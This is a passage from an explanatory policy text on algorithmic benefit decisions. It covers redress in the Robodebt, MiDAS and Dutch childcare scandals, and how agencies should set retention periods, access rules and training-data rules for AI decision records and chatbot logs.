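Missing explanations seem to have delayed redress more than missing files did. The agency could list its fraud findings and review them once it decided to. But its notices had not told people the evidence behind the accusation, and some learned they had been accused only when the state took their money. When people sued, the state argued that they were too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the seizure of their property, not from the earlier notices. The court allowed claims for damages in 2022, and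 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. By then, some of the accused had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

#### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or applied the rules to them too harshly. It could demand back a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a risk model helped select applications for checking, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. Officials received no explanation of a high score.

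The decisions were hard to reverse legally because the country's highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. Many parents had already lost their cases or missed the deadline, so parliament had to pass special compensation laws.

Poor records held up redress more here than in Michigan. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. A 2017 memo in which an in-house lawyer recommended compensating one group of parents became public only in 2020. The government then offered recognised victims a flat €30,000, which it could pay without reconstructing every loss. Parents who had lost more needed an individual assessment, and assembling their files caused long delays. By 2025 about 70,000 people had applied and the government had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, but many were still waiting for full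 compensation.

Families had lost homes and relationships in the meantime. Statistics Netherlands also found that the authorities had removed more than 2,000 children of affected parents from their homes. It did not find that the scandal had made removal more likely than in comparable families, so the count does not show how many removals the scandal caused. If it did cause some of them, compensation cannot give those families back the years they spent apart.

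| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions began | 2015 | 2013 | About 2005 |
| Large-scale repayment or compensation began | 2020 | 2017 | About 2020 |
| Main problem with records | No fortnightly earnings; evidence of officials' knowledge emerged late | Notices did not explain the accusation | Incomplete or blacked-out files |
| Latest state | Fixed payments due by March 2027; individual ones from mid-2028 | Settlement approved in January 2024 | Individual assessments still under way in 2025 |

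Australia and the Netherlands offered fixed sums because individual losses take so long to establish. A fixed sum reaches people sooner, but gives some more than they lost and others less. Better records would ease this trade-off, because an agency could calculate many losses without asking people for papers they no longer have.

### The case for finality

There are good reasons not to keep every decision open forever. Pryce needs to know that she can spend this month's €420 without the agency demanding it back in 2031. Other people rely on decisions too, such as a landlord who signs a lease because the tenant receives housing benefit. Reopening old cases also takes staff away from new ones, and evidence gets harder to find over time.

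These arguments are weaker when the agency caused the error and held the evidence. The Robodebt claimants could not have judged their first settlement properly without documents the government had. A strict deadline would also reward an agency for discovering its own faults slowly.

Reopening rules usually balance these interests with time limits and exceptions. The US Social Security Administration can reopen a decision on retirement or disability insurance for any reason within 12 months. It has four years if there is good cause, such as new evidence or an obvious error, and no time limit in cases of fraud.

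German social law gives more weight to who would gain from the correction. If an authority wrongly withheld a benefit, it must generally correct the decision even after the appeal deadline, with back payments for up to four years. If it wrongly granted one, it usually cannot take the money back from someone who relied on the decision in good faith and has already spent it. People who gave false information, or should clearly have known about the mistake, are not protected.

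The housing agency could adopt a similar rule for faults in its system. It would correct underpayments for as long as it could establish the facts, but recover overpayments only from people who caused the mistake or should have noticed it. Pryce would get her €480 even if she discovered the error three years later. A household that had unknowingly received and spent an extra €30 a month would not have to pay it back.

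## Deciding how long to keep records and who may see them

Pryce could recover her €480 three years later only if the agency still held the evidence. That evidence includes her pay, her employer and her working pattern, and the longer the agency keeps it, the more likely someone is to steal or misuse it. Agencies need records for appeals, audits and archives, but they also have reasons to delete them, including security, the right to erasure and *data minimisation*, the principle that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. An agency has to balance these by setting a *retention period*, which is how long it must or may keep a record before deleting or archiving it.

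### A late appeal after the log has gone

Suppose Pryce spent that summer in hospital and never rang the agency. The appeal body can accept a late appeal up to 13 months after the decision letter for a good reason, and benefits tribunals in Britain have a similar limit. The agency deletes its logs after six months, the minimum under the AI Act, so they could be gone before Pryce appeals.

| Date | Event |
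|---|---|
| 4 June 2026 | The system recommends the cut |
| 10 June 2026 | The agency posts the letter |
| 10 July 2026 | The normal time for an appeal ends |
| 4 December 2026 | The agency deletes the log of the recommendation |
| 10 July 2027 | The appeal body admits Pryce's late appeal |

By July 2027 the log has been gone for seven months. If the agency kept only the letter and the payment history, it cannot show which pay figures the system used, which version ran or what the caseworker saw. Pryce's bank statements prove when her wages arrived but not how the system treated them.

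Keeping every record forever would avoid this problem, but a single breach could then expose all of them. At 10,000 records a month, the agency would hold 1.2 million after ten years, many of them about the wages, families and disabilities of people who stopped claiming long ago.

### What data protection law allows

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period. Article 5 lets an organisation keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, or longer for public archives, research and statistics if there are safeguards. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data the organisation needs for a legal obligation, a public task or a legal claim, and archives that erasure would seriously impair. If Pryce asked the agency to erase the June decision while an appeal was still possible, the agency could probably refuse.

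She may instead want the agency to keep data it no longer needs. Under Article 18, she can ask for this if she needs the data for a legal claim. She has to ask before the agency deletes it, so the decision letter should give the deletion date.

In its non-binding recommendation *Délibération no 2021-122 du 14 octobre 2021* (2021), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises organisations to keep logs of who created, viewed, changed or deleted personal data for six months to a year. They can justify a longer period, up to three years in the most common cases, if misuse of the data would put people at particular risk and they have documented procedures for investigating misuse. A legal obligation or a special purpose can justify more, for example where the log proves that the parties to a dispute had access to the documents. The time limit for prosecuting staff who misuse data does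 not on its own justify keeping logs longer.

These periods are meant for security logs, so an agency that deleted Pryce's whole decision record after a year would be misapplying them. But one log entry, which shows that her caseworker never opened the second screen, is also evidence about the decision. The agency should copy that entry into the decision record and let the rest of the log expire.

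### What records law requires

Records law often restricts deletion. US federal agencies may dispose of a federal record only under a schedule that the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has approved. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a memo of 21 August, explains that whether AI material is a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it in a decision, circulating it or saving it in an agency system. The fact that an official created it is not enough. A prompt that an official saves in a case file and uses for official business is likely to be a record, while chatbot research that an official requests but never uses is likely not to be.

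Agencies can destroy some AI records quickly. A *transitory* record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for any financial or legal obligation. An *intermediary* record is one that staff use to create a later record, and they can destroy it once the later one exists. If a benefits office uses an AI summary to prepare a decision letter, it should keep the summary for as long as the case file. Treating the summary as intermediary and deleting it once the letter is ready would be a poor reading of the rules, because NARA also expects agencies' records policies to protect the rights of the people affected.

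Under the memo, an audit trail is not a federal record merely because it exists in an AI system, but it becomes one if the agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation. Until then, records law may not prevent its deletion, so an agency that needs the trail for appeals should capture it at the time of the decision.

Australia's guidance separates office assistants from decision systems more clearly. The National Archives of Australia (2026) considers most logs of prompts and responses low in value and warns against keeping them indefinitely just because a product does so by default. Keeping too much raises costs, prolongs the exposure of sensitive information and slows answers to information requests. But where AI automates or materially informs decisions, agencies may need to keep individual recommendations, inputs, instructions and audit logs. An agency should keep more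 supporting evidence the more it relies on the system.

Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice on the Management of Records*, public authorities should keep information for as long as they need it and then dispose of it. The National Archives revised the code, but does not appear to have published guidance on AI prompts and outputs. The UK Government's *Using AI to manage the digital heap* adds that government organisations must record why they keep or dispose of information, and that records of historical value go to the National Archives or another designated archive.

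In *Public Sector*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Clark (2025) confirmed that the code covers government use of AI and said retention would vary with the technology. Technology is a weak basis for setting a retention period. If a claimant has 13 months to appeal, the evidence is needed for 13 months, whether a chatbot or a scoring model produced the recommendation. Guidance from King County, in Washington State, instead bases retention on the content and function of each AI record.

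### Setting a period for each part

An agency does not have to choose one period for the whole record. It can divide the record into parts and set each period by the longest use that justifies keeping that part:

1. List the parts that people use for different purposes.
2. For each part, list its uses, how long each one lasts and the event that starts the clock.
3. Strike out any use that other data could serve, and any that amounts to "someone may want it one day".
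4. Take the longest use that remains and add a short margin.
5. Decide what happens at the end, and who may see the part until then.

CNIL's *Référentiel durées de conservation gestion des ressources humaines* (2026), a guide to retention periods for staff records, offers a good layout. For each type of data, it lists the retention period, when it starts, its legal source, and whether it is mandatory or recommended. For example, French employers must keep an employee's entry in the staff register for five years after the employee leaves.

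The housing agency first has to decide how far back it will correct underpayments. If it corrects them for as long as it can establish the facts, claimants will be protected only until it deletes the records. Suppose it chooses a limit of four years, the usual one for back payments in German social law.

| Part | Longest justified use | Keep for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, recommendation, versions, action, reasons and letter | Correcting an underpayment | Four years after the last payment the decision affected | Staff on the case, reviewers, appeal body, auditors |
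| Screen contents and list of panels opened | A late appeal | 14 months after the letter | Reviewers, appeal body, auditors |
| Log of who opened the file | Catching staff who browse | 12 months after each entry | Security team |
| Technical event log | Finding faults and attacks | Six months after each entry | Engineers |
| Override codes without names | Checking whether a correction worked | Two years after each entry | Team that improves the system |
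| Model versions, rules, tests and change log | Explaining decisions that used them | Until the last related decision record expires | Developers and auditors; the public sees a summary |
| Monthly totals | Public scrutiny and history | Permanently, in an archive | Everyone |

Until 10 August 2027, the agency would keep the list of panels that Pryce's caseworker opened. The extra month leaves time for an appeal made on the last possible day to reach the agency and stop the deletion. The agency would keep the pay figures behind her July payment until 1 July 2030.

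Deletion must stop when a dispute begins, even if the records are due for deletion under the table. The National Archives of Australia wants agencies to be able to suspend automatic disposal for legal proceedings, inquiries and information requests. In the United Kingdom, a public authority can commit an offence if it destroys requested information to avoid disclosing it. According to the ICO's *Retention and destruction of information*, the authority has a defence if it destroyed the information through routine disposal under a consistently applied schedule. The suspension should cover only the relevant records and end when the dispute ends.

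### Disputes over chatbot records

Chatbots complicate these schedules because officials use the same tool for important work, trivial questions and private matters. The British regulator, the ICO, advises in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts and outputs fall under freedom of information law if an authority holds them. Staff must search the tool when a request covers prompts or outputs, and should move official material into a system with proper retention periods.

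#### The minister's prompts

In January 2025 *New Scientist* asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. The department refused because the history included personal prompts and responses, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. The magazine then asked only for what Kyle had written in an official capacity, and received it on 11 March.

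DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025) contains seven questions and their answers. Kyle's questions included why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on and how to explain quantum succinctly. The release does not show whether any answer influenced a policy. In spring 2025, the department refused a wider request, listed in its *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025), for all ministers' exchanges with chatbots and for related documents.

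#### Washington's city logs

*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes how journalists in Washington State requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities and received thousands of pages. The logs showed that ChatGPT had written all or part of about half the sentences in a grant letter from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund. None of the government documents that Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI.

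The logs also showed how much staff had typed into the tool. One official pasted in an older resident's email about being unable to afford utilities and asked for "a sympathetic response". Others asked how to help an employee with ADHD or how to decline a birthday invitation. The cities redacted some confidential material, such as details of a police investigation, but someone has to read every such chat that a city keeps before the city releases it.

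No chats by elected officials turned up. Lund had used ChatGPT and Claude, but said she had not been logged in, so neither had saved her chats. She called the work "transitory" and said she now makes sure to log in. Washington law requires officials to keep most types of records, and a court there held in 2015 that even automatic logs of internet access were public records, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Digital Tide*. Nobody can check whether Lund was right about these chats, because they would have been saved only if she had logged in.

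Chat logs can reveal conduct that the finished document does not show. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* reported that a later story by Sanford led to an investigation. The story was about a Bellingham employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour a vendor for a city contract. A city that had deleted all its chats as low-value records would have had little to investigate.

#### The order to preserve deleted chats

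A court can also stop the company that runs the chatbot from deleting records. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's outputs for copies of their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to preserve all its output logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited users' wishes and privacy laws, and did not say it would do either.

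On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. Days later she declined to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. An official who had pasted a claimant's letter into an ordinary ChatGPT account and then deleted the chat could no longer assume that the letter was gone.

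OpenAI's preservation duty ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let the company resume normal deletion for most accounts. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had named.

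The parties then argued over whether OpenAI had to hand over the logs, not just keep them. In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders to produce 20 million chats, rejecting OpenAI's proposal to search for the relevant ones instead (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Wang ordered another 88 million in March (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that OpenAI had redacted its sample of 20 million so heavily that the court called it unusable (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, 2026). In early November the court had still not ruled on whether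 the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

An agency can reduce the risk of such a sweeping order if it can find and set aside the relevant records before a judge asks. It should also require its vendor to report any court order that stops the vendor from deleting the agency's data.

### Protecting the records that remain

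Several techniques reduce the harm that a kept record can do, but none of them makes a retention period unnecessary.

*Pseudonymisation* replaces names and case numbers with codes and stores the table linking them separately. A developer might see that claimant K-7731 received €730 on 2 May and again on 30 May, while a separate team holds the table showing that K-7731 is Pryce. Her employer could still recognise her from the amounts and dates. The data remains personal for the agency, which holds the table, so the GDPR still applies. In a case between the EDPS and the EU's bank resolution board, the CJEU ruled in September 2025 that such data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An agency that relies on this ruling has to check what else the recipient knows.

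*Key destruction* helps with backups, where deleting one person's file is hard. The agency encrypts each record with its own key and stores the keys separately. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once. Pryce's record needs at least two keys, because the list of panels expires in 2027 and the pay figures in 2030. If one key covered a month's records, the agency could not delete hers without losing 9,999 others.

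Deleting records by destroying their encryption key fails if someone has kept a copy of the key or an unencrypted spreadsheet. A future attack on the encryption could also make old backups readable. Anyone who can destroy a key can also destroy evidence in seconds, so the software should require two people to approve the destruction of a key and block it while a challenge is open.

*Storing references instead of copies* limits the number of places that hold the same details. CNIL recommends that a log refer to the data an official viewed without repeating it. A decision record still needs a copy, since the original figures may change, but one is enough. The housing agency should keep a dated copy of Pryce's pay in her decision record and have the access log and the override table point to it. Once the agency deletes that copy, the pointers reveal much less, but staff can no longer use them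 to recover the figures.

*Masked views* hide details that a particular reader does not need. The EDPS recommends them for the screens that officials use to review automated decisions. A caseworker checking Pryce's wages does not need to see her nationality or medical notes. However, masking can hide the deciding fact, such as an illness that explains a late reply. The reviewer should be able to reveal a hidden field by giving a reason, which the software logs. Masking does little for free text, such as a letter about rent in which a claimant may have mentioned an illness.

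*Aggregate publication* lets outsiders examine the system without seeing any files, but readers can sometimes identify people from small numbers. Suppose the agency publishes a total of 258 overrides and a figure for each office, but withholds the figure for its smallest office to protect the two caseworkers there. If the other offices' figures add up to 251, anyone can work out that those two made seven. To prevent this, the agency would have to withhold a second office's figure, combine offices or round the numbers.

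### Deleting a record without breaking the log

Deleting log entries on a retention schedule can conflict with keeping a tamper-evident log, which is designed to expose deletion. CNIL recommends signing and time-stamping logs when software creates them, and says that organisations may need to purge personal data from them automatically while preserving the logs' integrity.

Both are possible if the log contains no personal details. For Pryce's decision, the log would hold only an arbitrary record number, a time and a single hash computed from the encrypted record combined with a long random number. The agency would store the encrypted record, its key and the random number elsewhere. On 1 July 2030 it would destroy all three and add a new entry to the log: "Record R-5521 deleted under item 1 of the schedule, approved by two officers."

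The hash chain still matches when an auditor recomputes it, because nobody has changed an old entry. The auditor can see that a record existed, when it was made and why the agency deleted it, but can no longer read it. Without the random number, nobody can test guesses about Pryce's award against the remaining hash. The hash may still count as personal data while the agency holds the record, so the agency should restrict access to the hash until it deletes the record.

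The log cannot show whether a deleted record contained a mistake, so an agency could hide its errors by adopting a very short retention schedule and following it. An outside auditor should therefore approve the schedule and examine a random sample of records shortly before they expire.

### Officials as data subjects

Pryce's record is also about caseworker 218, who accepted a cut after 38 seconds without opening the second screen. CNIL warns that logs can reveal how staff behave at work and that using security logs for another purpose may be unlawful. It wants organisations to tell staff that logs exist, what they contain and how long they will be kept.

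Managers have good reasons to want override records to name caseworkers. A caseworker who always overrides cuts for relatives, or always accepts cuts for foreigners, harms claimants, and an office average may not reveal this. If a handful of caseworkers make most of the overrides, managers have to find out whether they are the office's best caseworkers or its worst. Managers also need to know who needs training, and the public can reasonably expect officials to answer for decisions about other people's rent.

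Trade unions can argue that an override log easily turns into performance surveillance. Caseworkers with difficult claims will override more often and take longer, so ranking staff on these measures would penalise those with the hardest files. Caseworkers can also protect their statistics by accepting whatever the system recommends. Similar fears helped to deter Poland's employment advisers from correcting their algorithm's profiles.

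Both concerns are legitimate, but they call for different data. To find a faulty rule, the agency needs reasons and case details from many caseworkers and hardly ever their names. To investigate favouritism, it needs one person's name and a specific suspicion. The agency can write that division into its rules:

- The team that improves the system sees override codes and case facts but no caseworkers' names.
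- Managers see totals for teams large enough to hide individuals. They set no targets for overrides, acceptances or speed, and publish no rankings.
- Blind re-decisions and planted test cases lead to training and changes to the system, not to punishment for honest mistakes.
- An investigator may link decisions to a name only if there is a specific sign of misconduct, and only with approval from someone outside the caseworker's line of management. The log records each such search.
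- The caseworker can see the evidence and answer it before anyone draws a conclusion.
- The agency consults staff representatives before launch and before any change to these rules.

In its checklist, the EDPS recommends that failures lead to reviews of the whole system, "not scapegoating". It also wants operators to be able to halt a system they suspect is faulty without risk of reprisal. These protections must not be used to hide a decision from an appeal body, which still needs to know what the caseworker did in Pryce's case.

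Pryce may not need the caseworker's name, however. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the CJEU held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, but not normally who they were. He could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and after the employees' own rights had been considered. For most claimants, "caseworker 218" and a statement of that person's authority should be enough.

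An agency should also be cautious about using software to evaluate caseworkers based on their overrides. The AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so the agency would be adding a second high-risk system to the one its caseworkers already use.

### Using case records to train models

Pryce gave the agency her data so it could decide on her housing benefit. Training the next version of the model on her file is a new purpose, and the agency needs a legal basis for it. Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" when they carry out official tasks. Consent is doubtful, since people who depend on a payment may not feel free to refuse. The most likely basis is a public task set out in law.

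The GDPR also requires a new purpose to be compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a suitable law permits the change. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people and which safeguards apply. A recital to the GDPR suggests that a compatible use can rest on the original legal basis, so the agency may argue that its housing-benefit law already covers training a model. That argument is fairly strong for correcting how the same system treats late wages, but much weaker for building a fraud detector, which could lead to investigations of people based on what they disclosed to get help. Health data needs a further justification under Article 9. The agency should record its legal basis and compatibility assessment for each model before anyone copies the files.

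A training set should contain much less than the decision records it comes from. To learn how to treat late wages, a model needs pay dates, amounts and the settled result, but not Pryce's name, her letters or the caseworker's identity. The contract should forbid the vendor to use the agency's records in products for other customers unless the agency has a separate legal basis for sharing them.

Training a model can also keep data in use beyond the retention schedule. If a developer copies Pryce's pay figures in 2028, the copy may outlast the original, which is due for deletion in 2030. The agency should give the training set its own deletion date and keep a description of the data, with totals and test results, so that it can explain the model later. After the training set is deleted, the model may still retain traces of the data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together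 the EU's privacy regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Before sharing a model, an agency should therefore test whether anyone can extract details about claimants from it.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) treats copies of agency records used to train AI as likely federal records, but its general schedules do not yet cover data held solely for training. An agency that wants to delete these data needs its own approved schedule, and should apply for one before assembling them.
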